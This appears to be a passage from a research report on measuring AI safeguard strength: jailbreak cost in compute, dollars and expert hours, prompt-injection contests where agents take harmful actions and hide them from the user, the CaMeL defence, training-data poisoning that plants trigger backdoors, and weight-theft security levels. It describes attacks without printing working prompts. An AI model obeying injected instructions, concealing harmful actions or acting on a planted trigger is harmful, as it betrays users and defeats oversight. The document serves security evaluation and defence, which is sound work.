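A customer who takes six minutes to write an email that works 2% of the time will need 50 emails on average, or five hours. For a $50 refund that comes to $10 an hour, which some people would accept.

Attackers can also choose their method, so the effort needed to break a whole system is the lowest expected effort of any attack in the attack set. Because nobody can search the whole set, a successful attack during testing gives only an upper bound on that effort, and someone may later find an easier attack.

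### The work factor

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from cryptography textbooks of the 1990s, which rate a system by its work factor, the computational effort an attacker needs to breach it. An attack matters if it is feasible on a realistic budget, not merely possible.

A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. An attacker who tries them one by one will need about 1.7 × 10³⁸ tries on average, half the total. At a billion billion tries a second, that takes about five trillion years. Adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's work and barely increases the user's.

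Nobody can do this calculation for an AI safeguard, because no known rule links its design to the number of attempts an attacker needs. Testers have to attack the system and record how much effort it takes. They have measured that effort in computation, money and experts' time, and the choice of unit affects which systems look strong.

### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked small open-weight models in three ways. GCG, a gradient attack, uses the model's weights to search for a string of text that makes the model comply. PAIR uses a second AI model to rewrite the request after each refusal. JailBroken picks one of eight ready-made templates at random. An attack success rate after ten steps counts a step of each attack as the same effort, although a GCG step takes far more computing than a JailBroken step.

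They counted the arithmetic operations instead. For a model with N parameters to process L tokens takes about:

operations ≈ 2 × N × L

One gradient step tests 128 changes to the text, each taking one pass through the model, and calculates a gradient, which is counted as three more passes. Each pass takes about 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens in the text, so the step takes about 131 × 2NL operations before the model answers. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a text of 100 tokens, that is about 183 trillion operations (183 TFLOPs). Writing an answer of 250 tokens takes only 3.5 TFLOPs.

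A risk-compute curve shows what the attacker gets for this spending. For each limit of λ steps, the tester calculates two numbers:

- risk(λ) = the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within λ steps
- compute(λ) = the average operations spent per request by then, counting nothing after a success

The curve plots the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average computation used. Its main summary, C@50, is the average computation used by the time the attack has succeeded on half of the requests. If the attack doesn't succeed on half of them within the limit, C@50 is infinite.

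The next table gives C@50 in TFLOPs for requests from HarmBench, a public set of 200 harmful behaviors. The limit was ten steps.

| Model | Gradient attack | AI rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Infinite | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

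The gradient attack took 20 times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, but the template attack took only 2.8 times as much. An attacker who can choose would use templates, so the 20-fold increase gives the larger model little protection. Much of that increase also comes from model size, since the largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest and the compute for a gradient step is nearly proportional to size. The largest model was also harder to break, with the gradient attack's success rate after ten steps falling from 99% to 73%.

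The bottom two rows show that safety training made two attacks harder and one easier. The rewriting attack needed about 43% more compute and the template attack about 16% more. But the gradient attack, which had never succeeded on half of the requests against the original model, now did so with 189 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, while gradient attacks find strings unlike anything in the training data. That would explain why the training didn't help against the gradient attack, but not why it made the model more vulnerable to it.

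C@50 can also miss differences between attacks. On one version of the Tulu 3 model, the gradient attack and the rewriting attack both had an infinite C@50 because neither ever reached 50%, yet the rewriting attack raised risk seven times as much per unit of computation as the gradient attack. Effort also varied by topic. With templates, the safety-trained Qwen3 model took about five times as much computation to break on harassment as on cybercrime.

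The absolute figures call for some caution. The method is supposed to count the judge's compute as part of the attacker's effort. The judge is an 8-billion-parameter model that reads about 2,000 tokens per answer. By the formula above, that alone takes about 32 TFLOPs, more than the reported total for most of the template attacks. Counting the judge's compute in full would narrow the gaps between small and large models.

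None of these attacks needed much computing. A gradient run covering 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics card, or one to three minutes per request. A count of computing operations doesn't change when computing gets cheaper, so it is a good unit for comparing attacks on models whose weights are available. It is a poor way to judge whether a criminal would attempt an attack, because it leaves out the attacker's own time. Outsiders also can't calculate it for a commercial model whose size is secret.

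### FAR.AI's test of commercial models

Effort is easier to compare with a criminal's budget when it is measured in money. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, estimated in *AI Security Leaderboard* what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for four leading commercial models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

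The researchers started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, and the rest support it, for example by changing the form of the text or adding a follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in over 100 million valid ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red teamer put together by hand.

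The attacker's goals were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each domain. Half were specific technical questions that outside experts had reviewed, and the other half stated the harmful intent openly. Testing every combination on every request against four models would have taken over two million attacks, so the researchers filtered the combinations in three stages.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Share that must succeed |
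|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

The first stage rejects few good jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing, compared with 6% for one that works on 20%.

The results, from July 2026, divided the models sharply. The counts below include every jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of each random find |
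|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's combinations worked about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini, although the expert hadn't tailored them to either model. Expert knowledge was therefore worth much more than the API fees, but it didn't help at all against the two strongest models or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Newer models weren't always safer, since random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3.

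An automatic judge counted an answer as a success only if it complied, addressed the attacker's actual goal, and contained at least half of the harmful details on a list written for that request. The researchers compared the judge's results with people's labels on 600 answers. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes.

Those misses can push a strong jailbreak below the 75% threshold. Under the earlier correction for judge errors, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes, even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% and fail. The judge must miss fewer successes on the strongest jailbreaks, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on Grok 4.3. Still, the counts are probably too low, and random search's failure to find a universal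 biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

The zeros for Claude and GPT are more convincing. People read 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successes that the judge had missed. However, those are older versions, and the researchers didn't check any model's passing answers for accuracy.

### Two ways to put a price on a jailbreak

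The researchers calculated the averages in the table above by dividing what they had spent on each model by the number of jailbreaks they found. This is a fair measure of cost for someone who wants many jailbreaks, but an attacker usually needs only one.

Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost to a sequential attacker, who stops at the first success. This attacker takes combinations from the pool in random order and tries each on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker continues to 103 requests in total, enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is:

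cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V ÷ W) × D

- **c** is the average price of one attempt.
- **s** is the average chance that a combination passes the first screen.
- **V** is the number of combinations in the pool.
- **W** adds up every combination's chance of passing both tests, so it is roughly the number of usable jailbreaks in the pool.
- **D** is a correction for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful combinations are all different and rises as they become more alike.

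Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen, a pool of 1,000 contains 20 usable jailbreaks, and D is 1.5. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination, which costs about 88 cents. The attacker tests 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 combinations, or 75 after multiplying by D, and spends about $66. Without the screen, the same search would cost about $390.

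The correction for duplicates is debatable, because someone drawing from the pool at random finds the first of ten similar jailbreaks as quickly as the first of ten different ones. Similarity matters more to the developer, who might block all ten similar ones with one fix.

These are the estimates for the sequential attacker:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (each) |
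|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | >$14.2k |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | >$14.2k |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | >$14.2k |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | >$14.2k |
| Biological | >$14.2k | >$14.2k | >$14.2k |

A model's weakest domain can differ between the two measures. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, calls cyber Grok's weakest domain and puts the cost of breaking it there at $24, which is an average per jailbreak found. For a sequential attacker, cyber was the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. Near-duplicate jailbreaks would produce this pattern, and so would jailbreaks that only just reached 75%. The announcement also says that an attack costing $58 worked in every domain, but the technical report found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

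The ">$14.2k" entries mean that no combination passed. W would then be zero and the cost infinite, so Timm and colleagues replace W with 3, using the rule of three. They say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This claim is too strong because the formula gives an average cost. If the average is $14,200, about one attacker in ten will succeed after spending $1,500 or less.

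The entry is identical for all four models. It also stays the same if the attacker skips the screen, although skipping it makes the other entries several times larger. The entry therefore reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any model. If the researchers had tried twice as many combinations without success, it would have roughly doubled. It doesn't show that Claude and GPT are equally hard to break, or that Grok is as strong as either in biology.

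The other dollar figures also depend on the settings. Across the alternative screens the researchers tried, the median ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini. The order of the models never changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar figures.

### What the prices leave out

All 1,500 combinations that Timm and colleagues tested were static. They left out adaptive methods, which adjust an attack in response to the target, because running one for every combination and request would have cost too much. These methods include Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search that got past Anthropic's filters in the study by Zhu and colleagues. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can work well against the strongest models, where static attacks stop making progress. An attacker using one might therefore be able to break Claude Fable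 5 for less than $14,200.

The prices are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they include API fees but not the work of collecting and adapting 67 techniques. An attacker starting from nothing would spend more, and one who knows which techniques work would spend less.

For these reasons FAR.AI uses the test as a lower limit. Under its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques should reliably get a model to give practical help in the five domains. A model that fails can be broken in ways that other developers already prevent with defences they have described publicly, though passing doesn't show that a model is secure. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly fail this standard. Treating the test as a lower limit seems a sensible use of the data, because the result depends on whether universal jailbreaks were found and not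 on their exact price.

Tests of newer versions of these models use different measures. Gray Swan's tracker, for example, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Dividing one by its rates for chemical weapons, given earlier, gives a rough number of attempts needed to get one answer, about 18 for Gemini 4 Neon and about 71 for GPT-6.2 Astra. This estimate assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and it does not measure the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak.

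### Counting experts' hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. To count, the jailbreak has to extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would give it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives four comparisons:

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
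| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes for the older model | Over 7 hours for the newer |
| Provider | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Topic, on the same model | 10 minutes outside biology | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Access | 20 minutes with open weights | 5 hours for a well-defended closed model |

The first row is the most quoted because it implies a 40-fold improvement in half a year, but it compares two different kinds of work. The expert took ten minutes to find and apply a public attack on the older model, while the newer model required a new attack. The ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing the public attack. Ten minutes is still the right figure for an attacker, who can use that attack too, but the newer model may not take 40 times as long as the older one to break from scratch.

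The third row matters most to a buyer. A developer can truthfully report that its model took hours to break on biology, even if the same model takes only minutes to break on other topics. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. Among the models in a public contest, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

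Hours are an imperfect measure of effort because they depend on who is attacking. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric", although he leads this work at the institute. His team has improved its methods whenever defenders made progress. It could probably break the older models faster now, so a rise in hours may understate how much the safeguards have improved. Human testers also often miss the unnatural but effective inputs that automated attacks find, as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) points out.

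More recent figures are higher but less precise. In 2026, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to the notes to a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* He also said that FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model. The estimates fit the institute's trend, but they come from an interview rather than timed tests.

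Developers often report total red-teaming hours instead. The 2025 paper that introduced Anthropic's filters, for example, reports thousands of hours. This total doesn't measure the time needed to break a system. If 100 people spend 20 hours each, the test shows how well the system withstands 20 hours of work by people like them. It shows much less about how the system would withstand one person working for 2,000 hours, because the 100 people will have spent much of their time on the same early ideas.

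Some developers also pay bounties to outsiders who report a way past their safeguards. If someone claims a $10,000 bounty, at least one person was willing to do the work for a chance at that sum. An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret, because the work may be worth more than $10,000, or the people who could do it may not have heard of the offer, or they may have found a jailbreak and not reported it.

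### A cost that one person pays for everyone

All these measures assume that the person who finds a jailbreak is also the one who uses it. If finding it costs F, using it costs m each time, and n people share it, then:

cost per use = F ÷ n + m

Suppose an expert's three weeks of work on the bookshop's agent are worth $3,000, and sending the finished email takes $2 of a customer's time. One person acting alone would spend $3,002 to get $50. If 100 customers share the jailbreak, the average cost per use falls to $32. The attack becomes profitable at the 63rd customer, so the shop's safety depends on whether the owner can block the email before then.

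Some developers release models that are still vulnerable to publicly known jailbreaks. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) describes a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model that worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers could therefore find a working jailbreak on the day the new model came out without spending time or money to develop one. Estimating the expert time or API fees needed to discover a new jailbreak would not have measured that risk.

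A tester can report the effort needed to find a jailbreak, the effort needed to use it, and the time the developer takes to block it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a similar approach. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a rating that also covers a jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. The rating is modelled on the scores that security teams give to software flaws. Jailbreaks for the best-defended models may spread less, because they are becoming valuable enough to keep secret.

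### Attackers who can go elsewhere

Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon doesn't need any particular model. The cost that matters to this attacker is the lowest among all the models that are capable enough:

attacker's cost = the lowest cost to break of any adequate model

In the FAR.AI test, the lowest cost of breaking any tested system was $102 for chemical threats. Raising the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 from $14,200 to $1 million would not have changed that minimum. Open-weight models lower it further if they are capable enough, and they are not far behind closed models. The AI Security Institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

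A strong safeguard on the most capable model therefore gives defenders more time. The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when attackers can easily use it. A few months may be enough to fix a known software flaw, but probably not to prepare a country for a new biological threat.

The argument doesn't apply to every goal. A thief who wants the bookshop's money has to get it from the bookshop's agent, however weak the florist's is. If the thief robs the florist instead, the bookshop still keeps its money. The effort needed to break one system is therefore a reasonable measure of how secure the money, addresses or other things it guards are. For general knowledge, evaluators have to compare that effort with the effort of getting the same help elsewhere.

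### When attacking gets cheaper

An estimate of effort in dollars or hours also goes out of date. If AI tools made the search for jailbreaks ten times cheaper each year, an estimate of $14,200 would fall to $142 in two years, even if the model didn't change. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes AI attackers trained by reinforcement learning, and jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that then worked on leading ones. An attacker who practises on a free open-weight model on their own computer pays very little per attempt and can't be banned for it.

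The evidence on that shortcut is mixed. Gleave says that gradient attacks transfer less well than they used to because companies now train their models in more varied ways. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed gradient attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the attacks succeeded on only 15% of requests, and using more computation stopped helping. This was a small test of one method, so other methods might transfer better.

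Developers can use cheap automation too, by running FAR.AI's kind of search before release and training the safeguards on whatever it finds. An operator can also make each attempt more expensive. Gleave considers account bans weak at present, because resellers make new accounts easy to get, and suggests a minimum deposit. In the worked example above, the attacker made about 1,300 attempts. If the operator banned each account after 20 attempts and kept its $20 deposit, the attacker would lose about $1,300 in deposits on top of the $66 in fees. Deposits help only while the operator can recognise the attempts and the attacker can't get accounts some other way.

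### Whether a finite cost can count as security

Security researchers object that a system anyone can break for a known sum is insecure, a position close to the strict standard of Nasr and colleagues described earlier. On this view, raising the cost of an attack from $58 to $14,200 does not make the system secure, because someone will pay the higher price.

Taken literally, the objection would rule out ciphers too, since the five trillion years of computing needed to break one is also finite. A cipher is secure because breaking it takes far more computing than any attacker can manage, and because decades of attempts have not reduced that amount much. Defenders can apply the same test less strictly to attackers with small budgets. Ehghaghi and colleagues accordingly argue that defenders should make attacks require enough resources to deter realistic attackers, and not expect perfect robustness.

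Gleave has also become more optimistic about defence. He spent most of his decade in the field believing the problem was unsolvable, but he now thinks defenders have the advantage in one area, stopping models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns. An attacker there has to keep the model complying for thousands of words without triggering a monitor. He is much less hopeful about requests with both good and bad uses, such as finding flaws in software.

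The reply works well for the bookshop, where the owner knows what a successful attack is worth. It is weaker for weapons, because some attackers would pay almost anything they could afford. Nearly all the terrorist plots in Zhang's data cost less than $50,000. A plotter with that much money could pay $14,200 for a jailbreak and have most of it left.

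## Attacks through outside content, training data and model weights

Unlike someone who uses a bought jailbreak, an attacker who plants a sentence on a web page, adds documents to the training data or copies the weights may never send the system a message. Researchers learn little about these attacks by counting replies to harmful requests, so they measure each type differently.

### Prompt injection has three parties

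A jailbreak involves a user and a system, and prompt injection adds an outside attacker. Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's agent where a parcel is, which is a permitted request. The agent opens the tracking page, where someone has hidden an instruction for AI assistants to email the customer's order history to a stranger.

An attack therefore has to count as successful when the agent takes a harmful action, since the text may look innocent. Emailing an order history is a breach if a stranger, rather than the customer, asked for it. A judge that reads only the agent's reply could miss the attack, because the agent might send the email and then tell the customer that the parcel will arrive on Tuesday.

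*AgentDojo* (2024), the set of simulated tasks that CAISI used, measures an agent's actions across 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. Hofer and colleagues explain that a program inspects the simulated world after each run to see whether the agent sent an email or moved money, for example, which avoids the errors of an AI judge. The benchmark also gives the agent the attacker's task directly, as if a user had asked for it. If the agent can't do the task even then, its failure to follow the injection isn't evidence of robustness.

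The original attacks were fairly simple, and the tasks involve only text. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in which some outside instructions are helpful. Including helpful instructions matters because an agent could resist injections by ignoring every instruction it reads, but then it couldn't follow a courier's directions for rebooking a delivery.

### A 3% success rate with every model broken

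The public contest that CAISI summarised tested whether attackers could also hide what they had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, with agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed the harmful action and an AI judge found no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

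Participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. The same data give several very different figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Successes as a share of all attempts | 3.2% |
| Successes as a share of the attempts that participants submitted for judging | 12.8% |
| Models broken at least once | 13 of 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model | 8.5% of attempts, 37 of 37 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model | 0.5% of attempts, 13 of 37 scenarios |

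(The last two rows leave out four scenarios from a preliminary round.)

The 3.2% is an average over attempts, but a model counts as broken after one success. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, so a 0.5% rate meant roughly 60 successes. The pooled rate also depends on which models people chose to attack. With the same models, it would have been about 8.5% if everyone had attacked only Gemini and about 0.5% if everyone had attacked only Opus.

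The concealment rule lowered the rates by different amounts. About 16% of attempts made Gemini take the harmful action, and about 53% of those also passed the judge that checked its reply (0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 8.5%). For Opus, only 24% of the attempts that led to the harmful action passed that judge, which implies that about 2% of all attempts led to the harmful action. Gemini therefore looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus to concealed attacks, but only about eight times as vulnerable if every harmful action counts. Both numbers matter to the bookshop's owner, because a stolen order history can't be recovered whether or not the customer notices, but a refund might be if someone notices it quickly.

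Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing an injection and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked companies to turn off their filters. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates average over many clumsy attempts, so they aren't an upper bound for an attacker who reuses an attack that already works. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, 45% succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53% on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Opus.

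In these reruns, an attack's success depended heavily on which model it came from. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A tester building a stock of attacks for checking new agents should therefore collect them from the hardest targets. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

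*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier contest, in which about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced over 62,000 successes, a pooled rate of 3.4%. Every model again failed, this time on every targeted behavior. Attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviors with a single query, depending on the model, and the share approached 100% for most models with ten queries. The single-query figures are far above 3.4%, probably because they come from attacks that had already proved effective.

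Repetition alone could explain most of that rise. If each query had a 20% chance of eliciting any given behavior, ten queries would elicit 89% of the behaviors (1 − 0.8¹⁰). So the agents probably had no large group of behaviors they would never carry out, unlike the models given harmful requests in some of the jailbreak tests described earlier. The models in both contests date from 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better on a first attempt. Operators still need the figure for ten attempts, because a web page can contain ten injections as easily as one.

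### What CaMeL guarantees

All these rates describe models that might obey an injection. CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design that held up well against AutoDojo, instead limits what an injection can change even if a model obeys it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but no untrusted content, and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
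2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts specific facts, such as a delivery date.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan. It labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks those labels against the operator's rules and allows or blocks the action.

The hidden line on the tracking page reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send email. The line might make that model return a false delivery date, but it can't add an email to the plan. This holds for every wording of the line, so it is more like the certificates for image classifiers than an attack success rate.

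CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover a dishonest customer who directly asks for a forbidden refund, because CaMeL trusts the user's request. It also trusts the output of some tools, and its threat model excludes attackers who control one of them. False data can still cause harm too. If the plan is to refund lost parcels, a tracking page that falsely reports a loss could trigger a refund unless the owner has written a rule against relying on that page.

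CaMeL's rules also apply to one action at a time. The owner can require that refunds go only to the original card, but can't easily require that every refund is eventually followed by a returned book, because no single action can be checked for this. Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the whole plan before it runs. They translate the plan into a diagram of all the paths it could take, and a program searches for one that breaks a rule. The diagram simplifies loops, so this check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

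*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects to CaMeL's use of Python because some Python features make it hard to prove where information can flow. A tester of a CaMeL agent should therefore spend little time rewording injections and much more on the operator's rules, the trusted tools and the software that enforces the labels.

### Poisoned training data

Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They chose gibberish as the attacker's goal because they could measure it without further training. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose by more than 50. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size.

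An attack that makes the model produce gibberish could stall the bookshop's inbox, but it wouldn't get anyone a refund. Souly and colleagues came closer to a useful attack when they fine-tuned a Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They didn't test whether a flaw planted in the original training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In their experiments with a trigger that made the model switch languages, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

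Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous goal end to end. They trained three models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. When a trigger appeared, the agent was meant to issue a command to download and run the attacker's program. The table shows how often the agent issued such a command in at least one of 32 runs.

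| Model size (parameters) | Trigger that occurs naturally in the victim's requests | Trigger that the attacker has to plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The clean training hardly helped. For the largest model and the natural trigger, the rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

This extends the earlier work to harmful actions, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to cause them. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Hu and colleagues tried these smaller amounts only with the planted trigger, so the number needed for the more effective natural trigger is unknown. The rise with model size is worrying,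 but the largest model tested is still tiny by commercial standards.

Poisoning is very hard to measure in a finished model unless the tester knows the trigger. The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and never issued the command on a standard set of prompts without the trigger. Researchers measure success rates on models they have poisoned themselves, so the rates apply to a way of training models and not to the particular model a customer buys. Repeating the experiment on a leading model would mean paying for its training again.

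Inspecting the data one item at a time can fail too. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a few poisoned examples could fail to plant a trigger alone, yet succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples helped the model learn that the trigger distinguished the poisoned ones. The bookshop's owner trains on old emails, so thousands of honest messages could make a few malicious ones more effective instead of diluting them.

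Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what the agent does, for example by having a person approve risky commands. Testers can test this kind of safeguard without knowing the trigger, by making the agent attempt a risky command and seeing whether anything stops it.

### Security levels for stolen weights

Developers can't calculate a success rate for weight theft from repeated real thefts. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, instead defines five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker that it calls an operational capacity (OC).

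| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals who make moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | OC4: leading state hacking groups, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | OC5: the most capable institutions, in their top-priority operations |

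Each level includes the measures of those below it. At SL2, for example, the developer keeps the weights on servers and off personal devices. At SL3, employees can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and at SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave.

To decide which defences belong at each level, the researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts helped rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. A defence against a method generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

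A security level is therefore an informed judgement about a set of precautions, not a test result, although higher levels do require tests by outside hackers. The judgements are least certain for the two strongest classes of attacker, because the experts agreed much less about those than about the others. RAND also admits that a single scale is a simplification. For example, OC3 includes both foreign crime groups and a company's own staff because stopping either takes a similar investment, even though the two require partly different defences.

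RAND gives a reason to distrust the prices put on attacks by states. A tool for breaking into a browser might cost $500,000 to develop, but an intelligence agency that already owns one can reuse it for much less. Shared jailbreaks raise the same problem, except that the savings there go to many attackers instead of one organisation.

### When the weights are public

The levels stop being useful once a developer publishes the weights, since RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies of weights that anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al.) lists 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models.

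In the threat model, every attacker now has the same access as someone who has stolen the model's weights. The refusal rate then matters much less, and it is more useful to measure what the model can do after a serious attempt to remove its safeguards.

*TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of such attempts, including fine-tuning and changes to the model's internal calculations while it runs. Zhang describes a related assessment by OpenAI before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Given that result, a low jailbreak rate on the unmodified model would provide little reassurance.

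Few developers seem to evaluate open-weight models in a way that fits these risks. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed standards, and most met none.

Developers have their best chance to act before release. UK AISI and its research partners found that removing harmful material from the training data can be more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, without much loss of performance. This filtering may help least against an attacker who has the removed material and can train the model on it.

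Public weights can also help an attacker who never tampers with the deployed model. If the bookshop's agent runs on an open-weight model, an attacker can practise injections on their own copy of it. The attacker still can't remove the shop's filters or its cap on refunds, so a tester should record separate results for the downloadable model and for the shop's system.

### One score or a profile

The results for one system may now include a percentage of attempts, a number of documents, a security level and a guarantee that holds only under certain assumptions. A buyer might reasonably want a single number instead. The obvious way to get one is to convert everything into money:

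expected yearly loss = the sum, over all kinds of attack, of attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose a developer's agents encounter a million injected web pages a year, 0.5% of the injections succeed, and each success costs $50. The expected annual loss is $250,000. Suppose also that one group a year tries to steal the weights, a theft would cost $1 billion, and experts put the chance of success anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. This adds between $100,000 and $10 million, so the total is between $350,000 and $10.25 million. Halving the injection success rate would reduce the total by $125,000, which is too small to notice within that range. The score would mostly reflect a guess about theft and obscure the injection success rate, the only rate that had been measured.

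Another option is to rate each part of the system by the weakest attacker who can break it and report the lowest rating. This needs no prices, but it can give very different systems the same rating. If amateurs can trick an agent into paying a refund, the system gets the lowest rating whether its weights are safe from spies or stored on an unprotected server.

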